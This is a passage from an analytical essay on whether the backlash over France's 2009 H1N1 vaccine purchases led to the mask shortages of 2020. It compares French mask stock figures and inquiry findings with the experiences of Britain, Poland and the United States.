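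Then a single dose proved to be enough for most people. The order would now have covered the whole population with about 20 million doses to spare, even after waste. Few people wanted the vaccine, and by March 2010 about 5.7 million had taken it, less than 9% of the population. The government cancelled 50 million doses but still spent €365 million on the vaccine, or about €64 for each person who took it.

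Bachelot's other disputed choice was to vaccinate people in special centres rather than at their family doctor's. Her reasons were practical. The vaccine came in boxes of 500 doses that nobody could split without a refrigerated laboratory, and staff had to throw away any opened vial at the end of the day. The centres wasted about one dose in ten, and thousands of doctors' surgeries would have wasted far more. This reasoning makes sense when people are queuing for the vaccine, but less so when they are hesitating, because a family doctor may be better placed to persuade them.

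She told the deputies that the only sound strategy in a pandemic was "maximum prevention", and that half measures were like the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Maximum prevention is a worse rule for buying medicines than the cost-loss rule, because it would justify almost any purchase. She had not really followed it herself, since assuming that a third of the population would refuse the vaccine was a half measure. She said she sometimes lay awake wondering whether she had set that share too high for a severe pandemic.

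### The inquiries of 2010

Both houses of the French parliament investigated the campaign in 2010, while PACE was preparing its own criticism. Bachelot testified to the lower house for three and a half hours on 15 June.

Ten years later, deputies read some of the conclusions back to her. The Senate had found the government's reaction out of proportion to the actual crisis. It had also criticised the organisation of expert advice, the distance between decision-makers and people in the field, and the WHO's secrecy and inability to manage conflicts of interest. The deputy Boris Vallaud quoted a July 2010 report that found no clear line between the experts, the WHO and the drug companies. According to the report, the large role the WHO had given to vaccination reflected the companies' influence.

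The lower house examined how the government had planned, explained and run the campaign. Jean-Christophe Lagarde, who chaired the inquiry, said in 2020 that Bachelot had made no mistake. He blamed an "absurd" plan by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which handles crisis planning for the prime minister. Bachelot also criticised the plan, under which the interior ministry took over from the health ministry at phase 4. Planners for bird flu had expected public disorder, but she thought H1N1 had not warranted the handover.

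Police also questioned her chief of staff and the director-general of health, the ministry's senior public health official, after the national audit court sent the government a formal communication. Éric Ciotti, who wrote the lower house's report on COVID-19, told her that nothing had come of it. Even so, officials who took over in 2011 knew that police had questioned their predecessors about buying too much, and that may have made a stronger impression on them than anything in the reports.

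### Counting the masks

The state stored two kinds of mask. A surgical mask catches droplets from its wearer, so the planners intended it mainly for the sick. An FFP2 mask fits tightly and protects health workers by filtering the air they breathe in. France began to buy both in large numbers after the bird flu scare. Xavier Bertrand, health minister from 2005 to 2007 and from 2010 to 2012, placed big orders with French factories after a visit to Beijing. He recalled in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Xavier Bertrand* (2020) that his Chinese counterpart had told him China would keep its masks for itself in a pandemic.

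Estimates of the mask stockpile's peak range from 1.7 to 2.2 billion. The lowest comes from *Ministre de la santé et de la prévention c/ consorts F* (2025), a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on a claim by the family of a man who died of COVID-19. The judges counted a billion surgical masks and 700 million FFP2 masks in 2009. Bachelot gave almost the same numbers but said that she had added 500 million masks at the end of the pandemic, for a total of 2.2 billion. Members of the Sénat, the upper house, gave the same total in a 2020 draft resolution, with 1.6 billion surgical and 600 million FFP2 masks. If Bachelot's late purchase consisted of surgical masks, her figures for each type differ from theirs by about 100 million. The Sénat's inquiry into COVID-19, Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2020), put the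 peak at "almost 2 billion".

For the years after that, the best figures come from people who were responsible for the stock, including Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, and François Bourdillon, the first head of the public health agency Santé publique France. The Sénat's inquiry also obtained the agency's data, which the same three senators summarised in *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (2020). The doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin published a count for early 2020 in *Coronavirus : sur l'évaporation des masques, Buzyn charge Santé publique France*.

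| Date | Surgical masks | FFP2 masks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 billion | 700 million | Conseil d'État |
| 2011 | – | 700 million | Deroche and colleagues |
| May 2012 | About 800 million | About 600 million | Bertrand, Assemblée nationale |
| May 2012 | 730 million | – | Touraine, Assemblée nationale |
| 2013 | 624 million, with 100 million more on order | 380 million | Outgoing director-general of health, Assemblée nationale |
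| May 2016 | 750 million | 700,000 | Bourdillon, Assemblée nationale |
| End of 2017 | 754 million | – | Deroche and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | 100 million | – | Deroche and colleagues |
| Early 2020 | 117 million for adults, 40 million for children | None | Le Quotidien du Médecin |

The drop from 2.2 billion masks in 2010 to 1.4 billion in 2012 is hard to explain. Part of it may be due to expiry, because a large quantity was reaching its expiry date in 2011. The later counts may also have left out some of Bachelot's last order.

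The mask stock shrank unevenly after the scandal. The FFP2 masks disappeared between 2011 and 2016, while the stock of surgical masks stayed at roughly 700 million or more for most of the decade and then disappeared within two years. An explanation of the shortage has to account for both losses, and the second began eight years after the H1N1 vaccine campaign.

### From state stock to employers

With so many masks close to expiry, the health ministry asked the High Council for Public Health, an expert panel that advises the government, what to replace. In its opinion of 1 July 2011, the council advised reserving FFP2 masks for the health workers most at risk. This was sensible, since people had found the masks uncomfortable in 2009 and had often worn them incorrectly. The council also proposed a rotating stock, in which the state would release older masks to hospitals for everyday use before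 they expired and buy new ones to replace them. According to Deroche and colleagues, the ministry did not follow up on the proposal.

That October the government revised its pandemic plan. The Conseil d'État recorded that the government wanted to learn from the H1N1 response, which people then regarded as oversized, and chose to favour flexibility. This was a sensible lesson from a year in which officials had been unable to move away from worst-case planning. But the new plan did not specify how many masks the national stock should hold, and it made each employer responsible for its own staff's protective equipment.

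In May 2013 the SGDSN restated this principle in a document on protecting workers from dangerous respiratory diseases. Each employer, including each hospital, was to judge whether it needed a stock of masks. The document was not binding, and the state did not check whether anyone followed it. Lagarde pointed out that the head of a company with a few thousand workers has no idea how many masks a pandemic would require. Self-employed doctors, who treat much of the French population, had no employer to stock masks for them. Bertrand recalled that the budget and health ministries quarrelled at length over who should pay for these doctors' masks, and that in the end nobody paid.

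Bertrand and Touraine each date the change in policy to the other's time in office. Bertrand, a conservative, told the deputies that nothing important happened in 2011 and that the trouble started in 2013, a year after he had left. Touraine, a Socialist, told the Assemblée nationale that she had changed nothing and had followed the experts' advice of 2011. The Conseil d'État's chronology supports Touraine on the employers, since the plan of October 2011 already made them responsible. Her account of the FFP2 masks is weaker. She said that the stock had "logically" shrunk because fewer people were supposed to use them, which might justify a smaller stock but hardly a fall of 99.9%. Deroche and colleagues also found that the experts had expressly recommended keeping both types of mask in the state's stock, and that the 2013 document did not require the state to give up its reserve.

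### The stockpile agency

The masks belonged to EPRUS, an agency that parliament created in March 2007 at Bertrand's request to manage the state's emergency stocks and a reserve of health workers. He modelled it on the American emergency management agency and kept it outside the ministry, free of its staff ceilings and internal rivalries. The minister or the director-general of health still decided each year how many masks it should buy.

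The agency's budget fell after 2010. Bertrand said much of the fall came from the state not needing to repeat its one-off purchases of vaccine and equipment. There was also pressure to save money. In October 2011 Isabelle Vasseur, who reported on the social security budget for the lower house's finance committee, proposed cutting the agency's funding. Bertrand resisted, asking whether the agency could still renew its stocks, but he conceded in the debate that no public body could now ask for more than it needed.

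On 1 May 2016 the government merged EPRUS into the new Santé publique France. Bertrand called the merger the fatal blow. Bachelot argued that when one organisation handles both daily business and preparation for rare events, daily business always takes priority. She may be right in general, but the merger cannot have caused the loss of the FFP2 masks. Bourdillon told the Assemblée nationale that only 700,000 of them were left when he took over the stock in May 2016. The surgical masks were still there, many of them more than ten years old, and the merger could at most have contributed to the mistakes made with those.

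### Six hundred million unusable masks

In 2014 France adopted a quality standard that limited the bacteria allowed on surgical masks. The state had bought most of its masks between 2005 and 2009, so it needed to test them. The tests took place in 2018, after several delays that the senators could not explain, and about 610 million masks failed. Touraine maintained that the surgical masks had never carried an expiry date and that later assessments found them fit for the general public. If so, the state wrote off many usable masks because they did not meet a standard for medical use.

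The state did not replace the masks. In October 2018 the director-general of health, Jérôme Salomon, ordered 50 million new ones, with another 50 million if the budget allowed. Deroche and colleagues noted that this was not enough to replace even the remaining masks due to expire at the end of 2019. Santé publique France took eight months to place the order. The health minister, Agnès Buzyn, did not hear about the shortage until 24 January 2020, according to the Sénat's full report.

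Experts had meanwhile recommended a much larger stock. The deputy Hubert Wulfranc noted in *Covid-19 : un stock stratégique de masques de protection insuffisant* that the ministry had asked for their advice in November 2016 and that Santé publique France published it in May 2019. The group, chaired by the infectious disease specialist Jean-Paul Stahl, had delivered its report in August 2018 and appeared to call for a state stock of a billion surgical masks. The senators obtained emails showing that Salomon asked the agency to change this before publication. The agency replaced "stock" with "need", so the experts seemed to say only that the country would need a billion masks in a pandemic.

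Salomon no longer wanted the state to keep a dormant stock, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Sénat cible la gestion pré-Covid de Jérôme Salomon*. That is reasonable after 610 million masks went bad in a warehouse. But, as the senators objected, rotation keeps a stock fresh and has no bearing on how large it should be. Bourdillon testified that he suspected the decision-makers did not believe in masks for the general public, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*.

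Cost is a poor justification for the decision. The senators calculated that rebuilding the stock to a billion surgical masks in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, whereas the same masks cost €450 million during the crisis. Under the cost-loss rule, with C at 27 and L at 450, buying was worthwhile if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above 6%, even without counting infections. There were four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009, or about one every 25 years. At that rate, the chance would pass 6% within two years.

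A billion masks would have lasted the whole population less than a month, based on Ciotti's estimate that 100 million would cover everyone for two or three days. By mid-June 2020 the state had ordered 3.9 billion, for €2.8 billion. But a billion would have lasted much longer if only health workers had used them, and it was health workers who went without while the government waited for deliveries.

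### What investigators concluded in 2020

Three investigations examined the shortage that year, and they did not give the H1N1 affair the same weight.

The inquiry furthest from French party politics was the National independent Mission on the assessment of the Covid-19 crisis management, an expert mission that President Macron requested in June 2020. Didier Pittet, an infection control specialist from Geneva, led it. Its *Progress report* (2020) says that preparation for a pandemic had declined over the decade, "probably" because of both the criticism of the H1N1 response and the priority that the state gave to terrorism after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. The report gives three other reasons for the missing masks: the rules had changed without anyone assessing the consequences, managers had noticed the expired batches too late, and officials doubted that masks were much use. The mission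 also found that France's excess mortality was in the middle of the range for European countries, so the shortage did not make France an obvious outlier.

The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, gave the affair more weight and warned in its December 2020 report against underestimating the effect of the H1N1 controversies. It quoted Francis Delon, who headed the SGDSN from 2004 to 2014, as saying that ministers had come to see less political risk in doing too little than in doing too much. Didier Houssin, the director-general of health in 2009, said that the "violent criticism of 2010" had played a major part in weakening preparation. The deputies also blamed efforts to save money, a shift of attention to terrorism, and a false sense of security after France had come through several health scares without much harm.

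The deputies reported that France held pandemic exercises in 2005, 2006, 2008, 2009 and 2013, but none afterwards. Officials planned another for 2017, but delayed it until December 2019 and changed it to a smallpox exercise. Nobody updated the pandemic plan after 2011. In 2016 the director-general of health asked twice for a health emergency fund, and the government refused. Yet the deputies did not think officials had stopped believing in the danger. The government had described the risk of a new and highly lethal pandemic in its 2013 defence white paper, and did so again in 2017. Pittet's mission, by contrast, thought awareness of the risk had declined.

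The senators barely relied on the affair in their explanation. They attributed the shortage directly to Salomon's 2018 decision and secondarily to choices made throughout the 2010s, and their summary explains the loss of the masks without mentioning the backlash. They had the strongest evidence of the three because they used their legal powers to obtain internal documents and emails from the ministry and the agency.

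Party interest may explain part of the difference. Ciotti belonged to the conservative opposition, whose predecessors had governed in 2009, and they stood to benefit from saying that their minister had been right and that her critics had left the country unprepared. Members of Macron's party abstained when the lower house's inquiry adopted Ciotti's report, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Gestion de la crise Covid*. But the Sénat had a conservative majority, and its inquiry could have made the same argument.

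### How much the backlash explains

There is unusually direct testimony that the H1N1 response carried a political penalty. Bertrand said that after H1N1, people felt the government had done too much, that it had been expensive, and that it was time to save money. Bachelot said she could understand if the attacks on her had frightened some of her successors, but she left it to them to say whether money had influenced their decisions.

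All of these witnesses spoke after the shortage, and all had something to gain from the explanation. Houssin had helped run the response that parliament criticised. Delon's office wrote the 2013 rules, so it suited him to blame timid ministers. Bertrand had let the stock of surgical masks fall to 80% of the target, on official advice to wait for the 2013 budget before deciding whether to buy more. They were not necessarily lying, but after a disaster it is easy to blame an earlier injustice.

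The revised October 2011 plan is better evidence because it was written at the time, while people considered the 2009 response excessive. It left out the number of masks that the state should hold. The backlash therefore probably influenced the doctrine, so the two are not entirely rival explanations. Bertrand made the same claim about the 2013 rules, which he saw as the outcome of years of complaints that the health minister had spent too much and should not be in charge alone. His claim is plausible, but the experts had their own reasons for restricting FFP2 masks, and a government short of money would have liked the idea of employers paying even without the backlash.

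Expiry explains why France's FFP2 masks became unusable, but not why nobody bought new ones. The masks expire on a known date, and the state had managed to buy 700 million of them before. Terrorism took up planners' time from 2015, but it did not prevent anyone from ordering masks, so it does not explain the failure to replace them either.

Ministers' fear of being punished for overspending is a weak explanation for the shortage of surgical masks. The director-general of health who left in 2013 told the Assemblée nationale that the target was still a billion masks and that he had ordered 100 million two or three years after the scandal, when that fear should have been strongest. The stock then remained stable until 2018. Salomon, who let it collapse, did not tell his minister, so her fear of buying too much could not have been the cause. He may have remembered that police had questioned one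 of his predecessors, but the reasons on record are his dislike of dormant stocks and the doubts about masks. Lagarde said that Salomon had warned Macron about the mask problem in 2016, before Macron became president.

The backlash therefore probably contributed to the loss of the FFP2 masks, by helping to produce a plan without a target and to make savings easy to defend. There is little evidence that it influenced the 2018 decision, which did the most damage to the stock of surgical masks. A €27 million purchase that year would have restored that stock, whatever people still thought about H1N1.

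### What happened to the ministers

Bachelot's career survived the vaccine affair, although people sometimes say the affair ended it. In November 2010 she moved from the health ministry to another cabinet post, minister for solidarity and social cohesion, which she held until the change of government in May 2012. She then left politics and worked in broadcasting. On 6 July 2020, five days after her testimony, she became culture minister, and she held that office until May 2022.

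She was punished with mockery and years of suspicion, which she said had made her family suffer. That could still have deterred her successors, who in 2011 could see the hearings and the police interviews but could not know that she would return to government nine years later.

Officials who did too little faced penalties as well. Buzyn left the health ministry in February 2020 to run for mayor of Paris, and lost. In September 2021 magistrates of a special court for ministers charged her with endangering lives. France's top appeals court annulled the charge on 20 January 2023. The offence requires a law that imposes a specific and clear duty of care, and the judges found no such duty in the texts the magistrates had cited (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Gestion du Covid : la mise en examen d'Agnès Buzyn annulée*). The ruling left the investigation open, although Euronews (2023) reported that the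 court had thrown it out. The magistrates closed the inquiry in November 2024 without charging Buzyn, her successor Olivier Véran or the former prime minister Édouard Philippe (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Gestion du Covid-19 : pas de mise en examen*). In July 2025 the special court cleared all three (Euronews, *Three former officials in France cleared of allegations they mishandled COVID-19 pandemic*, 2025).

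In October 2023 the Paris administrative court of appeal held that the state had been at fault for not keeping enough masks, and awarded small sums to a dead man's family. The Conseil d'État overturned the judgment on 16 October 2025. It reasoned that a stock that turns out to be too small does not in itself prove fault, because the state must divide limited resources among many possible threats. By the same standard, Bachelot's vaccine surplus does not in itself prove that she was at fault.

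## Britain, Poland and the United States compared

If the backlash of 2010 weakened preparedness, the countries with the biggest scandals over H1N1 should have been the least ready for COVID-19. France had the biggest scandal. Britain also bought far too much vaccine, but an independent reviewer approved of the decision. Poland bought none, and Americans complained mainly that their vaccine came too late. Britain, Poland and the United States still ran short of protective equipment in the spring of 2020, so shortages could occur without a scandal like the French one, though a scandal could still have made them worse.

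### Britain's orders

British ministers decided to buy vaccine on 11 May 2009, a month before the WHO declared a pandemic (phase 6). Their scientific advisers had told them to order without waiting to learn more about the virus. They agreed to buy two doses each for 45% of the population and to decide about everyone else later. Three days later Alan Johnson, the health secretary, told the House of Commons the government intended to buy enough for the whole country. Negotiations for this early vaccine were still under way when the WHO declared the pandemic, so Britain bought under its sleeping contracts instead. On 17 June ministers confirmed that they wanted enough for everyone.

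Hine found that ministers had settled on full coverage before officials had set out the alternatives. Their expert advice on coverage dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile against bird flu. The government never asked its group of behavioural scientists, who could have estimated how many people would accept the vaccine. In France, Bachelot had at least assumed that a third of the population would refuse.

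Baxter was the only one of Britain's two suppliers to accept a break clause, and it did so only when the government amended the 2007 contract just after the outbreak. Manufacturers had trouble growing the virus, so the government ordered another 30 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline as insurance, bringing that order to 90 million. In April 2010 the company agreed to deliver just under 35 million. The government avoided taking about 60% of the order without a break clause, but still had far more doses than it could use. England alone had over 20 million unused doses that July, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*.

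Britain had spent £655 million on preparing for a pandemic and £587 million on responding to this one. Of this £1.24 billion, about £1.01 billion went on vaccines, antivirals and other drugs, and £115 million on masks, respirators and similar items. Masks give some protection against many respiratory viruses, but influenza vaccines and antivirals work only against influenza, so most of the money bought nothing that would help against a different virus.

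### "Proportionate and effective"

Hine published her review in July 2010, a few weeks after PACE had condemned the handling of the pandemic. She had spent three months on it, received over 700 documents and interviewed almost 100 people, including Flynn. She judged the British response "proportionate and effective", while one critic called it a "hugely expensive farce".

Her verdict was generous, given what she had found about the vaccine decision. The ministers whose work she was reviewing had commissioned her, and she wrote that she wanted to identify lessons rather than second-guess decisions. Ministers told her they had felt comfortable only with buying vaccine for everyone, because the virus might mutate and a contract was available. She understood this and did not criticise them. But a minister's comfort depends partly on what people will blame him for, which is a poor guide to how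 much vaccine a country needs.

Her own figures support a better defence, which is that the spending was sensible given what people knew in May 2009, even though it probably never paid for itself. Officials valued a life saved at £1.6 million, so the £587 million response had to prevent 367 deaths to cover its cost, leaving aside savings on hospital care and lost work. Britain counted 457 deaths, so the response would have had to cut the toll by about 45%, from 824. That is a lot to expect of drugs that shorten the illness by about a day and a vaccine that first arrived in late October. But in May the advisers' lowest estimate of the fatality rate was 0.2%. At that rate, about 30,000 people would have died if a quarter of the population had fallen ill, and preventing little more than 1% of those deaths would have covered the cost.

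British politicians also escaped the treatment that Bachelot received. Johnson had moved to the Home Office in June 2009, and his party lost power in the May 2010 general election, before Hine reported. British officials who read her review would have learned that ministers could buy too much vaccine and still be praised for it, so the review was not the source of any political penalty that later weakened British preparedness.

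### The dispute over Tamiflu

On 29 April 2009 Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would increase its stock of antivirals from 33.5 million courses to 50 million, enough for 80% of the population. Hine could not find a clear record of when ministers made this decision. Most of the stock was Tamiflu, and the country needed little of it. England's telephone and internet service for flu patients, which ran until February 2010, gave out 1.1 million courses.

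The four nations of the United Kingdom used the drug differently. The scientific advisers narrowly favoured giving it only to people at high risk, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did so, with some discretion for doctors. England offered it to everyone with symptoms. England then recorded about 7 deaths per million people, compared with about 9 in Wales, 10 in Northern Ireland and 13 in Scotland. These figures are weak evidence for the drug, because the four nations did not share a definition of a pandemic death and the virus reached them at different times and with different force.

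The question remained unsettled because Roche had published only some of the Tamiflu trials in full. Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues asked for the complete reports in 2009 and received them in 2013, after a long public campaign. In April 2014 they concluded that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, and it made some patients vomit. By then Britain's National Audit Office had reported that the country had spent £424 million on Tamiflu since 2006. The government had also written off £74 million worth because the health service had kept poor records of how it stored the drug.

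Other researchers disagreed with Cochrane. In 2015 a team led by Joanna Dobson re-analysed Roche's trials in *The Lancet* and found that hospital admissions fell by 63% among patients with confirmed influenza. Roche paid for the re-analysis through a grant. Cochrane had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, including many who did not have influenza and whom the drug could not help. Counting only confirmed cases is better for judging the drug's effect on influenza, while counting everyone is closer to what happens when a call centre hands the drug out by telephone. Only 0.6% of patients with the drug and 1.7% without it went into hospital, so a handful of cases could change the result. A pooled analysis of 15 trials in 2023 again found no clear reduction in admissions.

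Those trials mostly involved people who were not very ill, and provide little evidence about deaths. A large study of hospital patients from 2009 and 2010 found that those given Tamiflu were less likely to die. But it was not a randomised trial, and a patient who dies soon after admission has less chance of receiving any treatment. This evidence makes it reasonable to keep some Tamiflu for a severe pandemic, although the benefit might be small.

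The government kept its stockpile through the dispute. Selling it would have done little harm to preparedness if the drug barely works, although critics of the backlash might have counted the sale as a loss. Jefferson's complaint also differed from that of people who thought the WHO had exaggerated the danger of the virus, since his criticism of Tamiflu would have applied equally in a severe pandemic.

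### The influenza plan of 2011

Britain's next pandemic plan came out in November 2011 and was still in force in January 2020. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the country's public inquiry into COVID-19, described it in her *Module 1 report* (2024) as the only national strategy Britain had for a pandemic of any kind.

British planners did not lower their worst case after 2009, which suggests that H1N1 had not convinced them the next pandemic would be mild. The 2011 plan assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of the sick would die. For a population of 60 million, that comes to 750,000 deaths, the same figure as before H1N1. By 2020 the population had grown to 67 million, and the same assumptions gave 837,500 deaths.

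The government did plan to cope with less than the full worst case. Its new plan aimed to handle 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. This is the closest thing in the plan to a retreat after 2009, but Hine had cited pressure on resources when she told ministers to consider whether they wanted to pay for coping with the full worst case, and by 2011 the government was cutting spending almost everywhere.

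The plan also adopted Hine's first recommendation, that the response should be proportionate to the risk. This was a good lesson to draw from 2009, but Hallett complained that the planners never worked out what it meant. They described mild, moderate and severe pandemics vaguely and did not specify which measures would suit each. She wanted a plan with options for fatality rates from 0.01% to more than 10%, along with the likely costs of each option.

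Her most serious criticism concerned prevention. The planners assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through Britain and that local measures would buy little time, so they planned to treat the sick and manage the dead. The framework of 2007 already reflected this belief. Experience in 2009 may have strengthened the belief, because containment had worn out the staff and Hine could not establish whether it had slowed the virus.

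### The wrong pandemic

Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An influenza plan could count on antivirals from the first day and a vaccine within months, but neither existed for a new coronavirus. The health service routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them under a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections, but nobody had prepared to do this for a whole country. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told her that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines on when to use it or what it should achieve.

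Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, thought planning for the wrong disease was a smaller mistake than the doctrine of dealing with a pandemic's disastrous effects instead of preventing them. It suited him to blame an inherited doctrine, since he had been responsible for the plan for eighteen months before he abandoned it. But he has a point, because the planners expected hundreds of thousands of deaths even in a severe influenza pandemic, which the plan was designed for.

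Britain had not finished preparing for influenza either. In 2016 the government tested its arrangements for a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which exposed large gaps. By June 2020 the government had completed 8 of the 22 resulting recommendations, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Officials had noted in November 2018 and again a year later that the 2011 plan needed a "refresh", meaning only a minor update. The work was delayed partly because the government had moved people to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union.

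Money mattered as well. Hallett found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, defended his spending cuts by arguing that repairing the public finances had let Britain borrow heavily in 2020. Even if he was right, borrowing could not produce trained nurses or empty beds in a few weeks. The stockpile of protective equipment was also too small. The National Audit Office estimated in November 2020 that the stockpile had held about two weeks' supply of most items that health workers needed. It had no gowns, although advisers had recommended buying them in 2019.

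Hallett wrote that the mild H1N1 pandemic had lulled the government "into a false sense of security", as quoted in Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*. The planners of 2011 were preparing for up to 837,500 deaths, so BBC News cannot be right to take this to mean that they believed the next pandemic would be mild. An influenza pandemic also stayed at the top of the government's risk registers for the whole decade, so officials had not stopped believing the warning.

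British officials believed that the country would cope. The WHO had praised British planning before 2009, and Hine praised the response afterwards, though she warned against complacency in the same report. A government review in 2019 described the country's capabilities as world-leading, and early in the COVID-19 outbreak the deputy chief medical officer for England, Jenny Harries, called Britain an "international exemplar". H1N1 had tested the system only lightly, but people treated the result as evidence that it was ready. This complacency was almost the opposite of alarm fatigue, because it came from approval of the 2009 response rather than anger at it.

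Hallett warned that closer surveillance of new infections produces more false alarms, and that cynicism about alarms raised without good cause can undermine trust in later ones. She made this point about disease monitoring in general and did not offer it as an explanation for what went wrong in Britain. Although she could compel documents and heard 68 witnesses, the nine major flaws in the British system listed in her summary do not include fear of another row like the one over H1N1.

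### Poland's refusal

Ewa Kopacz, Poland's health minister and a doctor, refused to buy any pandemic vaccine. In November 2009 she defended the decision in parliament by asking whether her duty was to sign contracts that were good for Poles or good for drug companies.

Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, objected to three of the manufacturers' terms. They wanted the Polish state to take on liability for side effects, they asked for considerably more per dose than for seasonal vaccine, and they would sell only to governments, whereas she wanted pharmacies to stock the vaccine so that people could decide for themselves. She also thought the companies had tested the vaccine on too few people, and said her lawyers had found about twenty doubtful points in the contract. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, supported her, but the human rights ombudsman, Janusz Kochanowski, threatened legal action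 because the government had left Poles without a vaccine.

The companies had reasons for these terms. When millions of people receive a new vaccine within weeks, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and some may suffer side effects too rare to appear in a trial. A company cannot easily insure itself against all the resulting claims, so asking a government to share the risk does not mean that it thinks its vaccine is dangerous. It is reasonable for a government that wants the vaccine quickly to carry part of that risk, although these terms left taxpayers paying for any harm as well as for the doses.

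By the spring of 2010 Kopacz looked far-sighted. The pandemic was fading, other governments were trying to get rid of their vaccine, and critics of the WHO praised her as the minister who had resisted the companies. After she testified to his committee in Paris, Flynn included a version of her main complaint in his draft resolution, which called on states to stop companies from "privatising profits whilst communitising risks".

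Her admirers also pointed out that Poland had fewer deaths for its size than Britain. Poland confirmed about 180, or roughly 5 per million people, compared with about 7 per million in Britain. France, which had vaccinated less than a tenth of its population, also had about 5, and Germany, with similarly low uptake, about 3. These figures do not show that refusing the vaccine was harmless, because countries differed in how many patients they tested, and a country that tests less confirms fewer deaths. The vaccine also reached most of Europe when the autumn wave was well under way, so even a very good one could have prevented only some of the deaths. To find out how many people died because of the refusal, researchers would need to estimate how many Poles at high risk would have accepted a vaccine in November and how many of those later died of influenza.

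Poland's decision not to buy vaccines looked better still from August 2010, when doctors in Finland and Sweden began reporting that some children had developed narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, after receiving GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine, Pandemrix. British researchers later put the risk at about one case for every 55,000 doses given to children and teenagers. Poland avoided this harm partly by luck. Kopacz had worried about side effects in general and about who would pay for them, but nobody had predicted narcolepsy. In a severe pandemic, a risk of that size would have been worth taking.

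A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a warning was mistaken or whether the Polish health minister was right to go without vaccine. If going without vaccine carries a 10% chance of disaster, nine out of ten ministers who refuse it will look wise afterwards, whether or not the risk was worth running. Whether her refusal was sound depends on what she could have known in November 2009. She knew much more than British ministers had in May, because the southern hemisphere had by then come through its winter without a catastrophe. That makes her decision easier to defend than it would have been in the spring. Leaving pregnant women and health workers without vaccine is harder to defend, since a country can buy a small amount without buying enough for everyone.

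Poland is also the clearest case of a politician gaining from doing less. Kopacz suffered no lasting harm from her refusal and became prime minister in 2014. Poland still joined the European Union's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, although her successors might have concluded from her example that refusing was safe. Governments in the joint purchase agreed to cover some of the manufacturers' liability. Kopacz had rejected a similar condition, but it was no longer an obstacle when a severe disease was spreading.

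Poland had no surplus of H1N1 vaccine and no scandal about waste, but it was still short of masks in 2020. That April, the government flew in protective equipment from China on the largest cargo aircraft in the world.

### America's missing respirators

The American government keeps drugs and equipment for emergencies in the Strategic National Stockpile. After the bird flu scare it bought just over 100 million N95 respirators, which are similar to the FFP2 masks that France stored. In 2009 it sent about 85 million of them to the states. It shipped the first in the spring, along with a quarter of the stockpile's antivirals, and many more in the autumn, when hospitals could not buy enough respirators.

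Hospitals wanted so many N95 respirators partly because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, advised staff to wear them when treating patients with the new virus. Several medical societies thought surgical masks were enough for most work. If they were right, the country used up many of its respirators for little benefit. Even so, the stockpile served its intended purpose, so this loss differs from that of vaccine that expires in a warehouse.

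The government hardly replaced the respirators. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million past their expiry date. About 20 million would have been left after 2009, so purchases over the next decade can have done little more than make up for wear and disposal. President Trump blamed his predecessor for leaving the shelves bare. The respirators had been distributed under President Obama, whose administration failed to replace them, but Trump had not replaced them in his three years in office either.

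Officials gave two main reasons for not replacing the respirators, money and priorities. The respirators had been bought with a special grant for pandemic influenza, and there was no regular budget for renewing them. From 2011 Congress cut spending across the government, and the stockpile's managers had to choose what to buy. They preferred drugs and vaccines that had no other customer, such as those against anthrax and smallpox, because manufacturers would stop making them if the government stopped buying. They expected hospitals to buy masks on the open market, which is a sensible assumption in a local disaster but not in a pandemic, when hospitals all over the world need masks at the same time.

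Lack of money does not fully explain the choice, because the government could have afforded the respirators by buying somewhat less anthrax vaccine. An N95 cost less than a dollar before 2020, so replacing all 85 million would have cost under $85 million, and the stockpile's annual budget was roughly half a billion dollars. The *New York Times* reported in March 2021 that for most of the decade nearly half of that budget had gone to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, which lobbied hard for its contracts.

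Replacing the respirators would have helped only briefly. In 2015, researchers at the CDC estimated that American health workers would need between 1.7 and 3.5 billion respirators in a severe influenza pandemic. The full 2009 stock would have covered 3% to 6% of that. Even so, those respirators could have protected hospital staff during the first weeks of 2020, while factories increased production.

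A backlash over waste explains very little of this. The American controversy in 2009 was about too little vaccine. Manufacturers delivered far fewer doses in October than officials had promised, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found in 2011 that the shortfall had damaged the government's credibility, though it also found that earlier planning had paid off. About 40 million doses expired in the summer of 2010, but the health department replied that too many was better than too few, and the matter soon faded. Nobody accused the stockpile's managers of buying too many respirators, and if anything, the experience of 2009 was an argument for buying more.

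### The three countries side by side

A backlash over waste is not the best explanation for what was missing in 2020 in any of these three countries. The evidence is strongest for Britain, where a judge could demand the documents. The evidence for the United States is mostly what officials told reporters after the shortage had become a scandal, when a tight budget was a convenient excuse. The claim that alarm fatigue after 2009 left rich countries unprepared therefore depends heavily on France, and even there it explains the loss of FFP2 masks much better than the loss of surgical masks.

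| | Britain | Poland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
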